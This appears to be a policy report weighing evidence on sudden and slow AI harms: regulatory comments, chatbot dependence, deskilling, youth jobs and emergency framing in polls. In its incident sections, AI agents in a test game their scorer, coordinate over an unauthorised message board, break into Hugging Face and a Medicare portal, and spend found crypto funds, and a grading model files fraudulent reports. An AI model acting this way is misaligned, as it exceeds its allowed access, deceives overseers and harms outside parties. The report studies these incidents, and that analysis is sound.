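- **Dose.** Doll and Hill could count cigarettes, but AI exposure has no agreed unit, which makes it hard to show that more AI brings more harm.

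These differences weaken the case for applying tobacco's later controls to AI as a whole more than they weaken the case for narrow rules. Flattery and pleas not to leave may persist through many versions of a chatbot, so researchers can study those features even if the product keeps changing. They could also use randomized experiments. Assigning people to smoke for 30 years would have been unethical, but a company can turn off a feature for a random group of users and compare how they fare with other users.

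Waiting also has risks. The California Report quotes an international panel's description of an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities improve suddenly. A good record so far may offer little reassurance. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

### Who gives regulators evidence

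American agencies usually ask the public for comments before they make new rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It used language models to find the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments labelled by hand.

Businesses submitted the most comments in the sample but cited less evidence than any other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in comments of equal length, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations relied more on laws and government documents than the companies they often represent.

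Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more often, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health policy. Just 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups, made 55% of commenters' citations to their own work. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet gone through peer review, though this figure comes from only 117 citations.

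These findings count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments. Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between businesses' frequent calls for evidence-based policy and the little evidence they cite. But a count of citations cannot show whether a source is good or changed a regulator's mind, and a cited website may contain a serious technical report. Companies can also influence officials in private meetings. The study also cannot detect research that companies keep secret, which was the main problem with tobacco.

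## What is known of sudden and slow AI harm so far

The evidence on AI harm is much thinner than the evidence against cigarettes was in 1964. AI agents broke into several outside systems in 2026, but the known damage is small, and predictions of much worse damage depend on tests of what newer models can do. Researchers have also found signs of slower harm, including dependence on chatbots, lost skills and fewer jobs for young people. Most of the studies of chatbots and skills lasted weeks or months, but the main worry is about effects over years.

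### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented sudden harm is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened during an OpenAI cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. The test used a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In its technical report, OpenAI identifies the two models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did much of the hacking.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

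OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible exercises. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were running, and set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Agents joined the attack even after recognising in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

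The investigators had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, though they say these tools are often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but METR states that it noted any omission important to its conclusions. METR adds that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by its concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

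Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose models were responsible, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials its services use. The company had found no evidence that the attackers had altered its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. The agents also got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud computing platform, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

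Even Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The larger sums in news reports don't measure that damage. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked for computing power worth $100 million, which OpenAI had not agreed to by 27 July. *50 петабайт улик* ("50 petabytes of evidence"; Antipov, 2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity at half a million dollars a day. At that rate, 100 days of work would cost $50 million, which could easily be more than the break-ins cost their victims.

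Hugging Face experienced the attack over a single weekend, but the problem had been growing inside OpenAI for two months. According to the company's report, agents communicated in unexpected ways in May through a system that stored software packages, then compromised that system and caused an outage in early July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the height of the attack to 11 to 13 July. As at the Philadelphia refinery, the emergency came at the end of a slower failure, and better monitoring in May might have prevented it.

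### Incidents that took months to find

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was working through roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company still considered Hugging Face the most severe case it had found.

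*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 published cases by 16 October. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, an agent came across a cryptocurrency wallet, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and used them for a payment nobody had approved. The agent made the payment in June, and OpenAI did not find out until September.

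The Australian government has published an unusually full record of one case. In the early hours of 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff noticed the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

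OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of some program files and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or left itself a way back in. The direct harm seems slight, but the incident led to a government taskforce and strengthened ministers' argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

The Medicare breach was acute in the ordinary sense, since it happened in about an hour. But nobody in Australia knew about it for almost three months, so nobody there could respond. This delay fits the EPA's definition of latency, which counts the time until someone detects an effect. Emergency teams and back-up systems, the usual preparations for acute harm, depend on someone noticing the harm.

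The published cases don't yet provide a reliable rate. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so 19 cases would be a tiny fraction. But a single case can involve hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has notified many more organisations than it has published cases. Most of the 19 date from May or June, possibly because of the models OpenAI was testing then or because it has searched those months most thoroughly.

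OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and now monitors all training and testing. If these measures succeed, there should be fewer cases from the autumn onwards, but a drop will be weak evidence that they worked unless the company keeps searching for cases as thoroughly as it did after July. It has already published one case from 6 October, in which a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

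### What incident databases count

Public databases cover more companies, but they are poor guides to how often harm happens or how bad it is. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, in which AI has done harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) describes the July attack as direct harm to property. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) covers a company's warning about its future products, which the OECD classes as a hazard because no harm had happened yet. A count of the entries would give the warning the same weight as the attack.

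METR's collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, but it depends mostly on what companies choose to publish. In one group of 24 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. These figures partly reflect how much each company had published, so they don't establish that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never caught.

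Trends in incident counts have a similar problem. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents for 2024 in another collection, the AI Incident Database, 56% more than for 2023. The rise could mean that AI was becoming more dangerous, or that more people were using it and more journalists were writing about it. To tell these apart, a database would need to record how much people used AI, as safety agencies do when they count road deaths per mile driven. It would also need to record each incident's cost, the number of people hurt and the time it took to detect.

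### The UK's December cyber tests

Because so little damage has occurred, predictions of sudden harm rely heavily on capability tests. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months designing, building and securing. The network has stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the main figures.

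| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer. Besides using known hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

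In April, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, passed a much easier test, taking over a small, weakly defended network, in only 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, the AI Security Institute reported. The two tests used different networks and models from different companies, so the exact rate of progress can't be calculated from them. But models went from occasional success against weak defences to constant success against strong ones in about seven months, which is very fast.

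Real attackers would face obstacles that the models did not. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. All 23 successful runs were against the same network, Zero Energy, so they are good evidence that these models can beat it but weaker evidence of how many real companies they could get into.

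*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular, adds tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the levels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

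### Amodei's estimate of a larger attack

Amodei estimated in September that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. That means between March and September 2027, so nobody can check the estimate directly yet. But it combines several claims, and some have more evidence than others.

The claim that agents would soon become much more capable has held up well. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet it failed every attempt at a network that two later OpenAI models beat every time. This comparison is incomplete because the institute did not test the internal model that drove the attack.

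Amodei also assumes that a future swarm would be about as badly aligned. The October case suggests that the problem has not gone away. Forlini reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, thinks automatic graders may have rewarded cheating in earlier training, which would have made the agents more likely to cheat again. Companies could correct that if they knew which cheats they had rewarded. OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so the danger depends partly on whether companies keep such safeguards on during their own tests.

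There is much less evidence that agents could spread across the internet and stay there. Zero Energy was one network with nobody defending it, while Hugging Face noticed its intruders and removed them within days. The agents were also running on OpenAI's computers, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. The persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that Amodei fears would have to survive the agents' makers switching them off. Few hijacked household devices could run a large AI model, but agents on a small number of powerful machines could control millions of weaker ones.

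The dollar figure is the most speculative part. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 cyber attack often called the costliest ever, did about $10 billion in damage. Even $200 billion would be 20 times that. The number of hijacked machines is a poor guide to cost, since the Conficker worm infected millions of computers in 2008 and 2009 without doing anything like that much damage. However, NotPetya spread from a single Ukrainian accounting program, whereas a swarm of agents could look for many ways in at once.

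The evidence therefore supports Amodei's warning about speed much better than his estimate of the damage. But the case for pacing does not depend on his exact figure, because a tenth of $200 billion would still be twice the cost of NotPetya. One investigator of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Testing that view would require simulating several connected networks with active defenders and measuring how long agents could remain on them after someone tried to remove them.

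### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

With slow harm, by contrast, the exposure is already happening. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but it is hard to show what this does to them.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the rest.

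That last result resembles the dose-response pattern that Doll and Hill found for cigarettes, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the small average fall in loneliness would have happened anyway. The average participant used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, far less than the teenagers in the lawsuits.

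*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with its users. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of frequent use brought no clear benefit to their mental or social wellbeing.

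The trial is some of the better evidence that chatbot design can cause dependence, because enjoying something less while wanting it more is a common feature of addiction. It supports one part of Gaia Bernstein's argument for regulating AI companions, that design matters as well as time spent. However, the trial found only early signs of attachment and could not show how many people would go on to give up friends, sleep or work.

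Other trials have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. One of their studies followed people for a week. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults a chatbot built for therapy and put another 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among chatbot users with depression, considerably more than in the waiting-list group. Some of this improvement may have come from getting any attention at all. The researchers also monitored the conversations for safety, which few ordinary users can count on.

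These results are compatible with one another. A conversation can comfort someone tonight and still make her less likely to call a friend next year. But a trial of one to four weeks cannot show whether that later effect occurs, just as the 1926 study of leaded petrol could not show the effects of decades of exhaust. Campaigners who cite the four-week trials as proof of lasting damage and companies that cite the weekly fall in loneliness as proof of safety are both using weeks of data to judge effects over years. The trial participants were also adults, while much of the worry is about children.

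Existing surveys of children measure chatbot use and preference rather than harm. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state. According to SmarterArticles, more than half used chatbots, and about two to four in each classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Some of those children might have said the same about books or video games. To see whether the preference leads to fewer friendships, Prinstein would have to question them again over several years, alongside similar children who rarely use chatbots.

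The most serious outcomes are also the hardest to count. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was over a million people a week. Its replies could matter a great deal to these people, but the estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal. About 1 in 20 American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a product with this many users would have many suicidal users even if it were harmless. The evidence still lacks a comparison between the suicide rate of heavy users and that of similar people who do not use chatbots, and the court cases cannot supply one.

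More than 30 specialists at a workshop recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, the World Health Organization reported in March 2026. According to SmarterArticles, Jake Linardon and 19 co-authors called in The Lancet Psychiatry in July for trials that compare AI tools with one another and for standard safety tests. Their article was about AI in mental health care, where trials are already normal. But most people who confide in a chatbot do so outside any clinic, and nobody records how they are a year later.

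### Skills that people stop practising

Doctors, pilots and programmers keep their skills partly by using them, so a tool that does the work may weaken those skills. The best-known evidence comes from four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible polyps during bowel examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

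The difference of six percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 10.5. An American study by Douglas Corley and colleagues (2014) linked each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate to a 3% lower risk of a later bowel cancer. On that basis, a lasting fall of six points would correspond to about a 20% higher risk for patients examined without AI. This is an extrapolation, because Budzyń and colleagues did not follow patients to see who developed cancer.

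Lost skill is not the only possible explanation. The doctors did not assign patients to AI at random. The centres also became busier after the tool arrived, so tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate without AI. If the tool helps at all, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. The study included only 19 doctors, all very experienced, so the result may not apply to trainees.

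The worry for trainees is that they might never learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and they had not finished the work significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

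Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, they have stronger grounds than Budzyń and colleagues for saying it caused the difference. But they measured one short session, and a programmer who needs those tools every day might soon catch up. The remedies also differ. A hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI to keep in practice, much as airlines have pilots fly by hand. A trainee would need an assistant that explains more and does less of the work.

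Whether a lost skill is harmful also depends on how often people have to work without the tool. Few people suffer from forgetting long division, but a doctor who has lost a skill by relying on AI has a more serious problem when the system goes down during a cyber attack. Slow harm could then make a sudden harm worse, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk would suggest. Nobody has yet measured how well hospitals that have used AI for years cope when it fails.

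### Jobs for young people

The employment studies cover the longest period, because statisticians were already collecting the data before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that in the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. In 2025 they had estimated a relative decline of 13%, using payroll records covering millions of workers. If the two figures are comparable, the gap has grown, as one would expect from a slow harm.

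Young workers in exposed jobs may have done badly for reasons other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole company could not explain the gap. They also found that older workers in the same occupations had held steady or gained, which fits the idea that AI replaces beginners' textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience. But a company that had hired too many junior programmers in 2021 would also have cut back on them in particular.

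Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Both findings can be true because a firm that stops recruiting keeps most of its existing staff, so beginners notice the change years before it appears in the total. Anyone who waited for total employment to fall would miss the early stage of the harm.

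*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), from the news site Head Topics, reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the labour market was weak in general. AI could still have had a smaller effect on top of the general decline, and Canadian firms may have adopted AI differently from American ones.

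All three studies share a weakness in how they measure exposure to AI. Researchers usually estimate which tasks in an occupation AI could do, and often do not know whether a particular employer uses it. If hiring fell at firms soon after they adopted AI, but not at similar firms that had not adopted it, that would be much stronger evidence that AI was the cause than a fall across an occupation.

Even a temporary shortage of first jobs can have lasting effects. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less than they otherwise would have, and took around ten years to catch up. If AI has closed off some first jobs since 2022, part of the harm is already committed, and those affected will earn less into the 2030s even if hiring recovers tomorrow. The comparison with a recession may be too optimistic, because employers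 need beginners again when a recession ends, but may not if AI is doing their work.

### Timing and missing measurements

| Harm | Timing observed | Strength of evidence | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into outside systems | Hours or days, sometimes after months of warning signs; often months before discovery | Strong that it happened; known damage is small, and most details come from the companies | Independent estimates of cost; incidents per million runs |
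| A swarm of agents takes over much of the internet | Not observed | Strong that hacking ability is rising fast; weak on spread, persistence and cost | Tests with active defenders and several connected networks |
| Dependence on chatbots and loneliness | Attachment grew over four weeks; short-term effects on loneliness are mixed | Moderate for adults over weeks; very weak over years or for children | Studies that follow users and similar non-users for years |
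| Suicide after chatbot use | Sudden, often after months of conversation | Detailed for a few deaths; weak on how often chatbots are a cause | Suicide rates among heavy users and similar non-users |
| Professionals lose skills, or beginners never gain them | Within three months for doctors; within one session for programmers | Limited: one observational study and one small experiment | Repeated tests of the same people working without AI |
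| Fewer jobs for young people | Gradual since late 2022 | Moderate in the US; mixed across countries | Hiring before and after each firm adopts AI |

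## Whether emergency language changes what people support

Some campaigners and politicians hope that warning of catastrophe will win support for action on AI. Since the 2023 pause letter, others have worried that such warnings draw attention away from harm that is already happening. Experiments suggest that the warnings make people worry more about catastrophe without making them care less about present harms. There is less evidence that they change which policies people support, and very little on whether they lead to laws.

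### Concern about present harms

The largest test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the US except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

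Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows the average effect of reading the catastrophe headlines compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (significant) | Not asked | +0.25 (significant) |
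| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (significant) | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested. The 0.42-point fall in May is the best evidence for distraction, because people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less. It narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm.

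The experiments cannot show how emergency language affects legislators, funders or newspapers. A survey respondent can give every danger a high score, but a committee that spends a month on extinction cannot spend that month on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar point by setting Hoes and Gilardi's result beside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

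Researchers could test that argument by counting hearings, grants and articles on present harms before and after the warnings of 2023, but they would still have to work out what caused any change. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment in AI and the alarm about it, rather than the alarm causing the investment.

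In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) also found that people's views of AI can change quickly. The views of 97 Americans shifted substantially after they read articles warning of severe risks from AI. Another 718 people read neutral explanations, some of which used human terms, such as saying that models "think". Those terms made little or no difference to readers' views. A text's content therefore seems to matter more than its vocabulary.

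At a Harvard book talk on extinction risk, the audience's median estimate of the danger from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But the study had no control group, and people who attend such a talk are probably unusually interested in the subject. Neither study shows how long the change lasted.

### Fear of many deaths at once

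People tend to fear an event that kills many people at once more than a hazard that kills as many over several years. Psychologists call rare events of the first kind, such as plane crashes, dread risks. Road accidents are a continuous risk.

Dread can cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying and some drove instead. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, compared fatal road crashes over the next 12 months with the average for 1996 to 2000, after a small adjustment for the trend earlier in 2001. He found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is about 1,600 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes. Traffic grew most on rural interstate highways, which people use for long journeys.

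The exact number of extra road deaths is uncertain. Gigerenzer acknowledged he could not rule out every other explanation, and *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* examines whether his earlier work committed an ecological fallacy by drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. Nobody knows how many of the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. An analysis with a different baseline gave 1,018 extra deaths for the last three months of 2001 alone, compared with 353 in Gigerenzer's first estimate.

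People's reactions also depend on their alternatives. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths did not rise. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reports that after the London bombings of 2005, people used the Underground less and bicycle accidents increased. If an AI disaster led a government to withdraw the chatbots with the strongest safeguards, some users might similarly switch to copied models with none.

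*When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, 2013) reviews several explanations for dread. People may fear events they cannot control, or not know how many deaths everyday hazards cause. Dramatic events are also easier to remember. Dread may also have evolved because a disaster that killed a hundred people could have wiped out an entire group of early humans.

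Bodemer and colleagues also argue that this fear can be rational. In their simplest example, a population of 40 loses either five young adults at once or one in each of five periods. It shrinks to the same size in both cases, but sooner after the single disaster, because the victims' children are never born. Simulations based on the US population showed the same pattern. However, the researchers assume that both risks kill the same number of people. Slow harms often kill far more, as cigarettes did, and in some of the simulations the difference shrank or reversed when the victims were old.

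Dread may not keep growing with the size of a disaster. *The Risks We Dread*, by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, links dread to the number of people someone knows well. Bodemer and colleagues report that fear in that study stopped increasing at around 100 deaths. If this is true of AI, a warning that everyone might die would frighten people little more than a warning of a hundred deaths. The research on terrorism concerns attacks that had already happened, so it is a better guide to how people would behave after an AI disaster than to how they respond to a prediction of one.

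### The word "emergency" in climate news

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested emergency language more directly by showing people news stories on Twitter that used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". The choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies or plans to take political action. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) adds that years of exposure to such language might build support for action or make some people stop paying attention.

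Researchers at the University of Southern California got a similar result with 5,137 Americans. USC Schaeffer's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* reports that "climate change" and "global warming" produced at least as much concern and willingness to act as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency". Support for climate policy was roughly the same whatever the term. Party mattered far more, since 91% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans were concerned about "climate change", according to the USC Price School. A New York University test of ten phrases on more than 6,000 people seems to have had a similar result, National Observer (2024) reported.

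These results give reason to doubt that the word "emergency" would win support for a pause in AI development. They are less informative about the acute framing as a whole. Most Americans had heard about climate change for decades and could learn little from one new word, but many have thought much less about AI. The climate researchers also changed only the name of a single problem, whereas people who describe AI as an emergency usually describe different events from those who describe slow harm, such as a cyber attack instead of lost friendships.

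### Which AI messages people act on

An experiment with 1,200 Americans comes closest to testing whether emergency language affects support for a pause. It compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about AI catastrophe. All of them raised support for regulation, and the hopeful message raised it most, partly by making people think that regulation would work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, which is some evidence that alarm can increase support for a halt in particular. But every message was about catastrophe, so the experiment didn't test whether people respond differently to sudden and slow harm.

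Campaigners have also tested which harms make people want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk came last.

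This ranking does not follow how quickly each harm develops. Job loss, growing inequality and worsening mental health are all slow harms, but messages about the last two did worse than messages about weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues think people respond to dangers they can imagine happening to themselves or their families. Their method shows only which messages people prefer to others, so the least popular one might still persuade some people. They did not ask about any specific policy.

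A British trial gave a different order. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about various AI harms and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the scores on an index where the top harm got 100:

- environmental damage, 100;
- job losses, 58;
- harm to relationships, 38;
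- human extinction, 14.

By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group had warned that messages that work in an experiment may not work outside it. The post offers some evidence from outside the experiment. About 300 people attended a London protest by the campaign group PauseAI, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison is unfair to PauseAI because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest.

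Campaigners can combine the two kinds of harm. The polling firm Engagious played messages to conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ending with future catastrophes. This order worked with men and women of both political leanings. However, focus groups are small, and Engagious tested support for "safety guardrails", which could range from a warning label to a licence.

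A more useful experiment would describe the same harm in two ways. Half the participants might read that AI could eliminate a million jobs in a month, and the other half that it could do so over ten years. Researchers could then ask both groups to choose between a pause, stricter rules and no change.

### How poll questions change the answer

Polls show that support for a policy depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option was to ban systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that this ban easily beat no regulation but lost badly to compulsory safety standards.

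Other polls asked about a halt without offering standards as an alternative. In September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan Bernie Sanders had announced with Representative Greg Casar, Common Dreams reported. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute the previous autumn.

| Poll | Question | Support for a halt |
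|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation? | 63%, against 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or compulsory standards? | 21%, against 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause and a superintelligence ban? | 68%, against 25% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Should advanced AI development pause at once until proven safe? | 64% |

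Polls put support for a halt at anywhere from a fifth of voters to about two-thirds, so campaigners and opponents could each truthfully cite a figure that suits them. The low figure is probably the better guide to what voters would choose if Congress offered them both options. The high figures show that most would accept a halt if the alternative were doing nothing. Many of Bryson Gillette's respondents seem to have held both views. The Future of Life Institute reports that 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% supported both this kind of development and an immediate pause.

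Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the AI Policy Institute offered data centres with safety rules as the alternative, rather than data centres without any. A majority supported stricter oversight of AI in all of the institute's questions on it, though support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

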